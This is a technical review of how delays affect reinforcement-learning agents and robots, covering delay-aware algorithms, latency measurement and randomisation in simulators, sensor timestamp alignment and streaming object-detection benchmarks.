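Over a network, delay changes from one message to the next. Ramstedt and colleagues extend the augmented state to hold the last observation, the last K actions, and the current observation and action delays, both as whole numbers. K is the longest total delay allowed. Without the two delays, the state doesn't show which of those actions have already taken effect.

K is a design choice. Ramstedt and colleagues recorded Wi-Fi delays between a computer and a flying robot and found outliers of up to a second, or 50 steps of 20 milliseconds. A newer message nearly always arrives before one that late, so the receiver can discard the late one. The researchers capped each delay at 80 milliseconds, or four steps, with no visible loss of performance.

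Delay-Correcting Actor-Critic (DCAC) uses the delay during training. SAC learns from stored experience, much of which an earlier version of the policy produced. Usually an algorithm can't replace the actions in that experience with the current policy's, because different actions would have led to different observations. But if the total delay is five steps, the next few observations don't depend on the newly sent actions. DCAC replaces those actions with the current policy's choices, creating a short stretch of experience that the current policy could have produced. It can then add up real rewards over that stretch and rely less on the critic's estimates.

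Ramstedt and colleagues ran each experiment six times and gave SAC the same augmented state as DCAC. With a constant delay of five steps, DCAC did much better than SAC. With the recorded Wi-Fi delays, only DCAC made substantial progress on a running task (the simulated cheetah), and no algorithm did well with a four-legged robot called Ant. DCAC requires the delay of each message, so it needs timestamps.

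### Ignoring the delay

The augmented state is one of four main ways to handle delay. The simplest alternative is to act on the last observation as though it were current. This requires no knowledge of the delay and works when a few actions barely change the state.

Walsh and colleagues tested learners under delay on Mountain Car, in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A learner that ignored the delay but spread credit over recent steps did almost as well as their best method at many delays, because each push barely changes the car's motion. The same kind of learner did much worse than random behaviour at longer delays in a W-shaped maze, where the agent must turn upwards at exactly the right cell to reach the exit above the central branch.

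A cautious agent could instead act once, wait for the result, and act again. This strategy worked well in the maze, though it was slower than necessary. Waiting is impossible in Mountain Car because the car keeps rolling. In another test world, the agent stood in puddles that reduced its reward while it waited.

López and Cruz (2026) make the newest comparison in *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?* They trained policies on eight simulated tasks with observation delays of 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, using 20 training runs for each combination and 20 test episodes per run. Their summary score averages performance over delays from 0 to 16 steps, on a scale where 0 matches random behaviour and 1 matches the best single episode by any algorithm.

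López and Cruz also propose a fix that doesn't change the policy's input. After an episode ends, the training program can look up the state in which each action took effect, because that state arrived as an observation some steps later. They give this aligned state to SAC's critic, while the actor still receives only the delayed observation. The critic isn't needed after training, so the policy needs no memory or extra computation.

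| Task | PPO | SAC | SAC with hindsight critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pendulum | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| Balancing a pole | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Balancing a double pole | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Reaching | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Running (cheetah) | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Hopping | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Walking | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Swimming | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

PPO and SAC both earned the full 1,000 points for balancing a single pole without delay, so the low scores in that row come from the delay. This fits the critical delay for a falling stick. The hindsight critic helped a lot on two tasks but made little difference on several others. With a delay of 16 steps, its results were also mostly unsatisfactory. Adding either past actions or a prediction of the present state to SAC's input helped about as much as the hindsight critic, and combining the critic with one of these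 additions gave the highest overall scores.

### Predicting the present state

A policy can avoid the enormous set of queues by using the queue only to work out where the world is now. Walsh and colleagues' version, Model Based Simulation, has four steps:

1. Learn from experience how each action changes the state.
2. Find the best policy for an undelayed world in which every action has its most likely result.
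3. Start from the last observation and apply the pending actions one by one in the model.
4. Take the action that the policy prescribes for the predicted state.

The method needs the length of the delay and a good model. Walsh and colleagues prove that in a finite, deterministic world it finds the optimal action in polynomial time, despite the trillions of queues. If the world is random but each action has its most likely result with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value is at most γδR/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward per step and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and only 1 per cent randomness (δ = 0.01), this bound is 99 and the largest possible total reward is 100, so the guarantee is almost useless unless the world is nearly deterministic.

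In practice the method does better than its guarantee. In a version of the maze where each move succeeded with probability 0.7, five consecutive moves all succeed only 17 per cent of the time, but prediction still did about as well as planning on the full augmented state.

Predicting only the most likely present state fails when the policy should account for uncertainty. Suppose a robot is walking towards a ledge, and its last reading and pending actions leave a 60 per cent chance that it is two steps from the edge and a 40 per cent chance that it is right at the edge. A policy that acts on the most likely state would step forward, but the sensible action is to wait for another reading. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (Liotet, Maran and colleagues, 2022) reviews some later methods that address this by giving the policy a belief, which is a summary of all the possible present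 states and their probabilities.

### Imitating an undelayed expert

Liotet and colleagues themselves take another route. They first train an expert policy without delay, which is usually much easier, and then train a delayed policy to copy it. Their algorithm, DIDA, runs in an undelayed environment as follows:

1. At each step, record which action the expert would take in the current state.
2. Pair that action with the augmented state that a delayed policy would have had, made up of an older state and the actions since.
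3. Train the delayed policy to output the expert's action from the augmented state.
4. Repeat, letting the delayed policy choose more and more of the actions, so that it also learns what to do after its own mistakes.

A simulator that waits for each action is useful here because it supplies the expert, and pairing each action in its recordings with an earlier state produces delayed experience. The method requires such an environment and a known, constant delay. Liotet and colleagues report high performance from relatively little training data on simulated walking, classic control tasks and trading.

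The learner can't copy the expert exactly because, as *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out, the expert has the current state and the learner has only the augmented one. The learner therefore averages the expert's choices over all the states it might be in. At the ledge, it has a 60 per cent chance of being two steps away, where the expert steps forward, and a 40 per cent chance of being at the edge, where the expert stops. So it steps forward 60 per cent of the time wherever it is, and falls off 24 per cent of the time. The expert also never demonstrates waiting for information, because it never needs to.

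### When computing causes the delay

These methods treat delay as part of the environment. But with large policies, much of the delay comes from the time the policy takes to compute an action, and engineers can choose how that computation runs.

Riemer and colleagues use staggered inference to remove the shortfall from inaction. If the world advances every 10 milliseconds and an action takes 50 milliseconds to compute, five copies of the policy started 10 milliseconds apart deliver an action at every tick. Starting them all at once would not help, because the five actions would arrive together and four would be overwritten.

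Two methods can stagger the copies in time. The first makes every copy wait until the longest computing time seen so far has passed. Actions then come at even intervals, which makes learning easier, but this method requires more copies. The second spaces the copies by the average computing time, which requires fewer copies but makes the intervals vary. With either method, the number of copies required grows roughly in proportion to the computing time.

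Each action is still 50 milliseconds old when it takes effect. In the worst case, the resulting loss grows with 1 − pⁿ, where n is the number of ticks that pass during the computation and p is the probability of the most likely next state in the least predictable situation. With p = 0.99, this factor is about 0.05 for five ticks and 0.39 for fifty. The policy also can't use the full augmented state, because when one copy of the policy starts computing, the others are still computing the actions that will come before its own.

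Riemer and colleagues tested policies of 1 million to 1 billion parameters on simulated Game Boy games at the console's normal speed of about 60 frames per second. In Pokémon Blue, which was divided into 295 battles and 93 attempts to catch a creature, staggered policies with 100 million parameters progressed faster than policies that alternated between acting and learning. In Tetris, where pieces keep falling, policies running a single copy did no better than random play at any tested size, while staggered policies did much better even at the largest size.

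Results on Atari games depended on how predictable the game was. Delayed policies could still beat human players in Krull, but they had great difficulty keeping up with humans in Boxing, where the opponent moves very randomly. Staggering also takes a lot of hardware. Each copy had its own processor core, and the largest policies needed several machines.

Anokin and colleagues apply a similar idea inside a single network. Normally all N layers process one observation before the first layer starts on the next. In a pipeline, each layer starts on new input as soon as it has passed on its result. If a layer takes time δ, the network produces an action every δ, but each action is based on an observation that is Nδ old. Anokin and colleagues add connections that skip layers, so the newest observation reaches the output after a single layer while older ones pass through more layers. Recent actions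 can enter by the same short path, which restores the Markov property.

Anokin and colleagues measured these networks' returns as a fraction of an undelayed policy's return. The best type of skip connection for each group of tasks reached 0.79 on four simulated robots, 0.96 on two small grid worlds, and 0.52 on six simplified Atari games. Among the robots, the simulated cheetah lost the most. To test whether the training method was at fault, they had the delayed network imitate an undelayed expert that scored about 11,000. The network scored 7,590, close to the 7,892 it had reached by ordinary training, so they conclude that the network itself sets the limit.

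Running the layers in parallel sped up computation by 6 per cent for a ten-layer network on an ordinary processor and by 350 per cent for a hundred-layer network on a graphics card. The trained policies had at most five layers, so nobody has yet shown the largest speedup and good control in the same network.

### Choosing how long to think

A fixed delay is wasteful when some decisions are easy and others hard. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose its own delay. It starts from a planner in the style of AlphaZero, the game-playing program that simulates many possible continuations before each move. More simulations give better moves but take longer, so the paper adds a small trained network, called the gate, that decides how long to plan.

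In Pac-Man, Snake and a real-time Tetris, each decision runs as follows:

1. The gate picks a budget k of one to four frames.
2. The planner starts searching, at 32 simulations per frame.
3. For k − 1 frames, a fast reflex policy plays. It is the planner's own network without the search, and takes about 2 milliseconds.
4. On frame k, the planned action takes effect.

The planner includes the reflex moves in its simulations, so it plans for the state in which its action will take effect. The gate decides how long to plan with a single pass through a small network, which takes negligible time compared with a search.

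Muppidi and colleagues also tested two board games, Speed Hex and Speed Go, in which the board waits but thinking uses up the player's clock. They compared the gate with planners that always used the same budget, over 100 episodes per game:

| Game | Best fixed budget | Learned gate |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man (points) | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris (points) | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake (points) | 14.91 | 16.54 |
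| Speed Hex (expected score per game) | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go (expected score per game) | 0.51 | 0.59 |

In the three moving games, every budget gets the same 32 simulations per frame, so the gains come from when the agent plans, not from extra computing. The gate's choices also make sense. In Pac-Man, it reacted at once when a ghost was close and planned longest when the ghosts were far away. In Tetris, it used one frame on nearly empty boards and two or four on crowded ones. It never used three frames, although three was the best fixed budget.

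Muppidi and colleagues then ran the three moving games in real time, with the game on one graphics processor and the planner on another. They tried three types of processor and five speeds, from 8 to 12 frames per second. Without retraining, scores at 9 frames per second stayed close to those in simulation. The slowest processor could not keep up at the highest frame rates. This is good evidence that a policy can learn in a simulator to handle its own computing delay, as long as the simulated world keeps moving while the policy computes. The real-time world was still a game, though, and the planner used a perfect simulator of it to predict where the reflex moves would lead.

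## Measuring robot latency and putting it into the simulator

Simulated delay prepares a policy for a robot only if it resembles the robot's own delay, so engineers measure latency on the assembled machine. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Send the robot a sudden command, such as a small jump in the target angle of one joint, and time how long the sensors take to report a movement.
2. Add a buffer to the simulator that stores recent observations and actions and releases them late.
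3. At the start of each training episode, draw the length of the delay at random from a range around the measured value. This is latency randomisation.
4. Train the policy.
5. Run it on the robot without further training.

### Timing the response

In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) measured latency on the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with two motors per leg, and included it in their simulator. The robot has a microcontroller that reads the sensors and drives the motors, and a faster computer that runs the neural network. Tan and colleagues sent a motor a burst of power lasting one time step and measured how long the resulting twitch took to appear in the sensor readings. The loop through the microcontroller alone took 3 milliseconds, while the loop through the faster computer typically took 15 to 19 milliseconds. Their simulator therefore needed a short latency for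 the servo that holds each motor at its target angle and a longer one for the policy that sets the targets.

In *Booster Gym*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on the Booster T1 humanoid robot. They commanded a joint to turn by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), and its reported position began to change 9 to 12 milliseconds later. Computing an action took less than 1 millisecond.

Google's table-tennis robot, an industrial arm on a sliding frame, needed more measurements because it also tracks a ball with cameras. In *Robotic Table Tennis*, D'Ambrosio, Abelian and colleagues (2023) logged timestamps throughout the software, from when sensor data arrived to when commands left. They measured hardware latency by timing how long the robot took to report that it had carried out a command.

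| Signal | Mean latency | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ball position | 40 ms | 8.2 ms |
| Arm position | 29 ms | 8.2 ms |
| Frame position | 33 ms | 9.0 ms |
| Arm command | 71 ms | 5.7 ms |
| Frame command | 64.5 ms | 11.5 ms |

The cameras have a latency of 0.8 milliseconds, so nearly all of the 40 milliseconds for the ball comes from other stages, such as finding it in two images and tracking its path. Adding the delays for the ball and the arm gives about 111 milliseconds. Amateurs hit the ball at up to 9 metres per second, and at that speed it travels a metre in that time.

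The robot's 71 milliseconds and the humanoid's 9 to 12 are not directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues measured the delay until the joint began to move, while D'Ambrosio and colleagues measured it until the robot reached its target. The right endpoint depends on the simulator. If the simulated motor already takes time to speed up, the delay should end at the first movement, or the simulator will count the acceleration time twice. If the simulated motor responds instantly, the time to reach the target is more accurate.

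### Delaying the simulated signals

Tan and colleagues' buffer stores each observation with its time. With a latency of L, the policy at time t should receive the observation from time t − L. This usually falls between two stored observations, Oᵢ and Oᵢ₊₁, so the simulator takes a weighted average:

O(t − L) ≈ (1 − w)·Oᵢ + w·Oᵢ₊₁, where w = (t − L − tᵢ)/(tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ).

Suppose the simulator stores a joint angle every 5 milliseconds and the latency is 12 milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds, the policy should receive the angle from 88 milliseconds. The simulator estimates that angle by adding 40 per cent of the angle at 85 milliseconds to 60 per cent of the angle at 90.

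Without interpolation between stored observations, delays have to be whole numbers of steps. For a policy that acts 50 times a second, with one stored observation per action, a range of 0 to 20 milliseconds would be reduced to two possible delays, 0 and 20 milliseconds. Interpolation suits angles and speeds, which change gradually, but not a sensor that reports only whether a foot is touching the ground, because values between contact and no contact have no meaning.

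Actions need a buffer too, and D'Ambrosio and colleagues interpolate between stored actions in the same way. The simulator can instead keep applying the old command for the first part of each control period. With 5 ms physics steps, a 20 ms control period and a 10 ms action delay, the first two physics steps use the old command and the last two use the new one. This is closer than interpolation to the behavior of a motor that holds its last command until the next one arrives.

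A delay buffer doesn't correct every timing error in a simulator. Tan and colleagues used the Bullet physics engine, whose built-in motor controller chooses a force that produces the right angle and speed at the end of the time step. A real servo has only the angle and speed at the start of the step. The simulated motor in effect uses a future reading, so it can stay stable at high gains that make the real motor oscillate. Tan and colleagues replaced the built-in controller with a model based on the physics of the actual motor.

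They then drew a latency between 0 and 40 milliseconds for each episode and varied the control period from 3 to 20 milliseconds. Because the latency stays constant within an episode, this kind of training prepares a policy for a delay of unknown length but not for jitter.

The table-tennis simulator also draws its latencies once per episode. D'Ambrosio and colleagues reduced jitter on the robot itself, for example by running the low-level control in its own thread so that a late command from the policy would not hold it up. They found that reducing the variation in latency improved performance more than reducing the average, because a policy can learn in simulation to allow for a steady delay.

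### Training with the wrong latency

The simulated Minitaur learned a slow walk in the original version of Bullet, which lacked the motor model and latency, but the real robot fell down immediately using that walk. With both added, the simulated robot learned a gallop that reached 1.34 metres per second in simulation and 1.18 on the real robot.

Tan and colleagues tested the additions more carefully on a trotting gait. For each version of the simulator, they trained 100 controllers and ran the three with the best simulated scores three times each on the robot. Controllers from the original simulator did poorly on the robot, even when training had included random pushes. Those from the improved simulator did about as well there as in simulation. This comparison changed the motor model and the latency together. They also report that controllers failed on the robot if either was missing, but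 they give no figures for latency alone.

Early evidence from table tennis is similar. In *i-Sim2Real*, Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues (2022) trained the Google robot to keep up rallies with people. They report that transfer from simulation "completely failed" until they simulated sensor latency, but they don't quantify the effect.

D'Ambrosio and colleagues later ran the missing experiment by training ten policies at each of five latency settings, 0, 20, 50, 100 and 150 per cent of the measured value, and changing nothing else. They tested only policies that earned more than 97.5 per cent of the maximum reward in simulation on the robot, so differences in the quality of training could not explain the results. Each policy was tested on three rounds of 50 balls. It scored one point for touching a ball and another if the ball landed on the far side of the table.

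Policies trained at the measured latency averaged 1.83 points per ball, and those trained at half of it averaged 1.33. The robot earned one point for touching a ball and another for returning it, so it returned between 83 and 92 per cent of balls with the full latency and between 33 and 67 per cent with half. D'Ambrosio and colleagues describe the results at 0, 20 and 150 per cent of the measured latency as very poor, although one policy trained without latency averaged 1.54. All of these policies had been nearly perfect in simulation, so a good simulated score does not show that the latency is correct.

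This experiment is the best available evidence that simulated latency matters by itself. It scaled all five delays together, so it can't show which matters most. The poor result at 150 per cent also shows that adding more delay in training is not always safer, presumably because a policy trained with too much delay swings too early.

Delaying the ball observations on the real robot did less harm. When D'Ambrosio and colleagues tested this on three good policies, performance held steady until the delay reached 150 milliseconds, when the robot swung too late and almost every failed shot hit the net. They think the policies tolerated shorter delays because the robot's software uses timestamps to estimate each reading's value at the moment the policy acts. These estimates can't make the arm respond sooner, which may be why the latency in training still had to be right.

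The researchers repeated the latency experiment on a related robot that catches balls in the head of a lacrosse stick. Policies trained with 0, 20 or 50 per cent of what they believed was the robot's latency caught at most 10 per cent of balls. Policies trained at 150 per cent did about as well as those trained at 100, and one of them matched policies trained further on the robot, which caught 85 to 90 per cent. This contradicted the table-tennis result, so the researchers checked their settings and found the wrong latency in the configuration file. The true value was close to the 150 per cent setting.

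Training with the right latency teaches a policy to allow for the delay, but the robot still loses that time. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024) describes a later robot that plays at amateur level, and still lists latency as a limit on its reactions to fast balls.

### Robots that walk and balance

Recent work on legged robots almost always includes simulated delay, but rarely tests its effect. Wang and colleagues trained the Booster T1 with delays of 0 to 20 milliseconds, which covers the 9 to 12 milliseconds they had measured. The robot walked on grass and on a 10-degree slope, and regained its gait within a few steps after a 10-kilogram ball hit it. They don't report results for a version trained without delay, so the robot's success doesn't show that the delay was necessary.

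*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (Roux, Chane-Sane and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim about Bolt, a robot with two legs, no arms, and feet that each touch the ground at a single point. Of everything randomised in training, it calls only joint friction and actuator delay indispensable. The delay ranged from 0 to 2 simulation steps. Without accurate joint friction in the simulator, the real robot collapsed at once. The paper says that smooth and stable movement depends on including the delay, but it gives no figures for this.

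The way delay is randomised also affects training. In *Hand-Eye Autonomous Delivery*, Chen, Lew and colleagues (2025) found that simulating delay was essential to stop a Unitree G1 humanoid from jittering. Training was difficult when every simulated world had a random delay. It went faster when half of the worlds had a constant delay of one policy step (about 33 milliseconds, as the policy acts 30 times a second) and the other half had none, and this was still enough to prevent the jitter.

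Chen and colleagues give no measurements for this comparison and don't explain it. One possible reason is that their policy's input leaves out its previous actions. Without them, the policy can't work out exactly which actions are still pending, so it has to find behaviour that works under every delay it meets, which is easier with two delays than with many.

Robots that balance on wheels need simulated delay because they can fall if their corrections come too late. Li, Bhimwal and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Energy-Efficient Air-Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain*, trained DoubleBee, which balances on two wheels and uses propellers to help it climb steps. In simulation, its observations arrive 20 milliseconds late and its wheel commands take another 40 to 80, for a total delay of 60 to 100 milliseconds.

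DoubleBee's centre of mass is 14 centimetres above its axle. As a rough estimate, if all of its mass were at that point and only the wheels kept it upright, the formula √(2/a), with a = 9.81/0.14, would give a critical delay of about 170 milliseconds. A delay of 100 milliseconds therefore leaves a much smaller range of workable gains than no delay, and nothing in training without delay would keep a policy within that range. The real robot climbed two 6-centimetre steps in 8 of 10 trials, but Li and colleagues report no test of the delay itself.

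A simulator does not always need an explicit delay. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) recorded joint data from a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, and trained a small network to predict each motor's torque from its recent positions and velocities. They used this network as the simulator's motor model. The policy transferred to the robot without further training, although their list of randomised quantities includes no delay. Because the network receives a short history, it can reproduce some of the lag in the motors, but not the time spent on sensing or running the policy.

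The Go1 policy was trained at 50 actions per second, but the researchers judged by eye that it moved better on the robot at 100. Halving the control period cuts the average delay from holding each action by about 5 milliseconds, which may have helped.

### Moving a policy to an identical robot

A latency measured on one robot may not be quite right for another. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) tested how well policies transfer between two robots of the same design. Each robot plays Atari games with a real joystick. A small computer runs the game on a 5-inch screen at 60 frames per second, without pausing for the robot to respond. A camera films the screen, and three servo motors move the stick and press the button.

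To measure the response time, they replaced the game with a program that displays a marker for one of the 18 joystick actions and starts a timer. The robot's software recognises the marker through the camera and moves the joystick. The timer stops when the joystick's wires carry the signal for that action. The response took roughly 165 milliseconds, comparable to a typical human reaction time. This figure is based on averages of 30 trials for each pair of joystick positions. It includes the display, the camera, the image processing and the movement, but no neural-network computation.

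The game advances about ten frames in that time. The policy chose a new action every 67 milliseconds, so two or three actions were usually pending. Its network received a running average of recent actions, which is a compressed version of the queue in the augmented state.

Javed and colleagues ran the learning algorithm directly on the robot in Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo. Each run lasted five and a half hours, and they repeated each game four or five times with the same settings. The policies improved at all six games, with consistent results across runs. The experiments took about 145 hours and needed no human help, partly because a reflex protected the motors from overload.

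They then took policies that had trained on one robot for six hours and tested them on that robot and on a second one with its own joystick. Scores were lower on the second robot in all six games and dropped most in games that require precise timing. In Pong, the paddle moved the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. In two of the games, Javed and colleagues let a policy keep learning after the switch, and its performance improved again.

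Javed and colleagues attribute the misses in Pong to a small mismatch in timing. That is plausible, but two copies of a robot can also differ in the positions of their motors or the stiffness of their joysticks, and the experiment did not vary timing separately. It also did not measure how much training in a simulator that waits for the policy hurts performance, because these policies learned with the full delay of a real robot from the start. For future work, they suggest testing simulator-trained policies on the same machine.

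### Range, measurement or adaptation

Latency differs slightly between robots, which is a reason to train on a range of latencies, but a wide range makes a policy slower. The robot elbow from the earlier calculations starts to overshoot when its correction rate k times the delay T exceeds 1/e. With a delay of 20 milliseconds, its correction rate can be as high as 18 per second without overshooting. If the range extends to 40 milliseconds and the controller can't detect the actual delay, the rate has to stay below about 9 per second to avoid overshooting, even on a robot whose delay is 20 milliseconds.

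Tan and colleagues measured this kind of trade-off for all their randomised quantities together. They tested controllers in simulations that varied one quantity at a time, including latency. Controllers trained with randomisation had steadier scores across these tests but a lower average. On the real robot, randomisation still helped. The best group of controllers was trained with randomisation and used a small set of sensor readings. In all nine of that group's runs, the robot stayed upright and trotted more than three metres. Tan and colleagues based their randomisation ranges on measurements plus small safety margins, and they recommend randomising only when necessary.

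Caution is less useful for hitting a ball. If the ball is moving at 9 metres per second, a timing error of 10 milliseconds misplaces it by 9 centimetres, more than twice its diameter, and swinging more gently doesn't correct the error. This probably explains why the table-tennis robot needed a nearly exact latency, and why changing the robot reduced performance on Pong so much.

Even an exact measurement of latency doesn't guarantee the best policy, because other parts of the simulator may be wrong. D'Ambrosio and colleagues got better results with hand-tuned values for the bounce of the table and paddle than with measured ones. They suspect the tuned values made up for the lack of ball spin in their simulator. A simulated latency could also compensate for unrelated errors, so the value that works best on the robot isn't necessarily the true one.

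A policy can also adapt to the delay it encounters. *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization* (Yu, Liu and Turk, 2018) distinguishes robust policies, which behave the same way on every robot, from adaptive ones, which use past observations to work out how the current robot behaves. It cites OpenAI's 2018 robot hand, which learned in simulation to handle objects, as an example of an adaptive policy. In principle, such a policy could infer latency from the time between its commands and the resulting movements if its input includes both.

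Yu and colleagues propose a third method. They train one network whose behaviour depends on inputs describing physical properties such as friction and mass. In a new environment, a search program tries different values for these inputs and keeps the ones that earn the most reward. They added a latency of 8 milliseconds for a simulated walker and 50 milliseconds for a simulated cheetah. Training had included no latency, so the search could only compensate indirectly, for instance by choosing the behaviour learned for a heavier body.

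On the cheetah, this method beat both a robust policy and an adaptive policy that received ten past observations. On the walker, it did about as well as the robust policy. The new environments also used a different physics engine, so the results don't isolate the effect of latency. The experiments involved no real robot.

Further learning on the robot works without knowing the latency and can also correct for other differences from the simulator. But it takes time on the robot, requires a way to measure reward outside the simulator, and exposes the robot to the policy's mistakes. For the ball-catching robot, the best policy trained at close to the true latency needed no further learning. A sensible default is therefore to measure the latency first and randomise over a narrow range around it, with further learning on each robot where small timing errors matter.

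Training at several latencies, as D'Ambrosio and colleagues did, is a good check on the measurement, but it takes a lot of work. Their tests of the table-tennis simulator, which covered latency and several other settings, took more than 450 evaluations on the robot and 22,500 balls.

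## Observations that are old or out of step

A simulator usually pauses the simulated world while it reads every sensor, so the joint angles and the camera image come from the same state. On a real robot, an image takes longer to capture, transfer and process than a joint angle does, so the image in the policy's input may be 100 milliseconds older than the joint reading beside it.

Suppose a robot's hand moves towards a cup at 1 metre per second, and images from a wall camera filming both reach the policy 100 milliseconds late. The hand covers 10 centimetres in that time, so when the joint sensors put it 20 centimetres from the cup, the image still shows a gap of 30. The sensors and the image always agreed in simulation, so training gave the policy no reason to prefer either. If the policy judges the gap from the image, it will close the fingers 10 centimetres too late.

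A camera on the wrist causes a different error. Its image shows the cup 30 centimetres ahead of where the hand was 100 milliseconds ago, but the hand has since moved 10 centimetres closer. Adding 30 centimetres to the hand's present position therefore puts the cup 10 centimetres too far away, even though the cup hasn't moved and both readings were accurate when taken.

Two sensor readings of different ages can combine to describe a state the system was never in, which is harder to correct for than a uniform delay. If both readings were 100 milliseconds old, they would describe the same past moment, and a policy that knew its recent actions could use them to estimate the current state.

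### Timestamps and a common clock

Timestamps let software correct for this. Each reading includes the time it was measured, and the software keeps a short history of joint angles. When a 100-millisecond-old image arrives, the software looks up the joint angles from when the image was taken, works out where the wrist camera was, and adds the 30 centimetres to that position. The result is the cup's correct position, and the newest joint angles show where the hand is now.

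If the cup is riding on a conveyor belt, the software must also estimate the cup's speed and adjust its position for 100 milliseconds of movement. Google's table-tennis robot uses timestamps to make this kind of correction. The estimate will be wrong if somebody picks up the cup during that time.

The timestamps must also come from synchronized clocks. Cameras and motor controllers often have their own clocks, and one that runs fast by 20 parts per million gains 72 milliseconds in an hour. For an object moving at 1 metre per second, that is a position error of about 7 centimetres. Devices can avoid this drift by regularly adjusting their clocks to a shared reference over the network.

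A shared clock doesn't help if the software timestamps an image when it reaches the computer instead of when the camera took it. Engineers can measure that delay by filming a movement that the joint sensors also record and finding the time shift at which the two recordings match best.

### A separate delay for each sensor

Another approach is to train the policy on misaligned readings. Imai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) did this in *Vision-Guided Quadrupedal Locomotion in the Wild with Multi-Modal Delay Randomization* for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view. On the real robot, a new depth image arrived every 33 milliseconds and a new joint reading every 2.5 milliseconds. The network took about 4 milliseconds to compute an action from joint readings alone, but about 40 when it also processed images. Adding the camera therefore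 also made the joint readings older by the time the network produced an action.

Their simulator delays the two kinds of reading independently:

1. For the joint readings, it draws one delay of 0 to 40 milliseconds per episode and interpolates between stored values, as Tan and colleagues did.
2. For the camera, it stores the last 16 images, one per control period of 40 milliseconds, and divides them into four groups of four by age.
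3. It picks one image at random from each group and gives the policy all four. The newest of them can be anything from 0 to 120 milliseconds old.

Imai and colleagues don't interpolate between images because the scene can change abruptly from one to the next. Averaging two depth images can put the edge of an obstacle at a distance where nothing stands. They tested several kinds of training in a simulation with moving obstacles:

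| Delays in training | Distance moved (no delay = 1) | Time steps in contact with obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 402 |
| Fixed | 1.7 | 546 |
| Random, with interpolated images | 1.2 | 95 |
| Random, with images picked from groups | 1.9 | 84 |

The real robot walked 1.4 to 1.9 times as far with the policy trained with random delays as with the one trained without, on a lawn with boxes and in a forest, and collided about as often. This is good evidence that simulating sensor delay helps a robot that uses a camera. It doesn't show that the two sensors need separate delays, because Imai and colleagues did not train a policy with one random delay shared by both.

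Later work has adopted separate delays without testing them. *QuadKAN* (Wang and Tao, 2025) uses the same method to compare types of neural network for a four-legged robot. All its policies were trained with the delays, and none ran on a real robot.

In *No More Blind Spots*, Gadde, Dugar and colleagues (2025) trained Cassie, a two-legged robot with four depth cameras. They first trained a teacher policy in simulation, where they delayed its map of the ground's height by 20 to 100 milliseconds and the motor torques by 0.5 to 3 milliseconds. A second policy learned to copy the teacher's actions from camera images. On the real robot, a separate computer processes the images and sends a summary to the main computer whenever one is ready. Processing and sending take less than 20 milliseconds, so the real delay was shorter than any delay in the teacher's map during training.

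Cassie still climbed onto blocks half a metre high. Table tennis policies trained with too much latency did badly, but they had to hit a moving ball. The ground is stationary, so even at Cassie's top training speed of 1 metre per second, a delay of 100 milliseconds shifts the map by only 10 centimetres. Training also shifted the map at random by several centimetres to imitate sensor errors.

As with other latencies, training on a wide range of sensor delays tends to make a policy cautious. Giving the policy the age of each reading, taken from timestamps, can reduce this caution. With either method, the policy still has to act on old readings.

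### Scoring a detector against the present

In traditional tests of computer vision, too, the scene stays still while the model processes it. An object detector draws a labelled box around each car or pedestrian in an image. The usual test compares these boxes with the correct ones for that image, however long the detector took. But if it took 700 milliseconds, a car crossing the road at 10 metres per second will have moved 7 metres by the time the boxes are ready.

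*Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) proposed a test that includes this delay. Video plays at 30 frames per second without stopping. At each frame, the test takes the newest boxes the detector has finished, whichever frame they came from, and compares them with the correct boxes for the current frame. A slow detector therefore loses points in every frame until its next result arrives.

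Existing detectors were tested on street videos filmed from a car. They were scored by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards both finding objects and placing the boxes around them accurately.

| System | Time per image | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate detector, usual test | 700 ms | 38.0 |
| Accurate detector, streaming test | 700 ms | 6.2 |
| Fast detector | 31 ms | 6.0 |
| Medium detector | 57 ms | 12.0 |
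| Medium detector that sometimes waits | 57 ms | 13.0 |
| The same, with forecasting | 57 ms | 16.7 |
| The same, with larger images | 93 ms | 17.8 |

Engineers often require a detector to finish before the next frame arrives, 33 milliseconds later at this frame rate. The fast detector meets this limit, but its boxes are so inaccurate that it scores no better than one that takes 20 times as long.

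A detector can give more current results by waiting for the next frame than by starting at once on the newest one. Suppose it needs 1.7 frame intervals per image. If it starts on frame 0, it finishes at time 1.7, when the newest image, frame 1, is already 0.7 intervals old. If the detector always starts on the newest image at once, its boxes are about 3 frames old on average when the test uses them. If it instead waits for the next frame, which is frame 2 here, the average falls to 2.5.

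Forecasting helps more. Li and colleagues use a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining predictions with measurements. The filter estimates the position and speed of each box, moves the box forward at every frame, and corrects it when a new detection arrives. This takes less than 2 milliseconds. The filter also makes up for part of the detector's delay, so a slower but more accurate detector becomes worthwhile.

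Extra hardware helps only to a degree. With unlimited simulated graphics processors, the best score was 20.3. *Chanakya* (2021) explains that additional processors let a system process more images per second but don't shorten the time each image takes. Similarly, running staggered copies of a policy doesn't shorten the time each action takes to compute.

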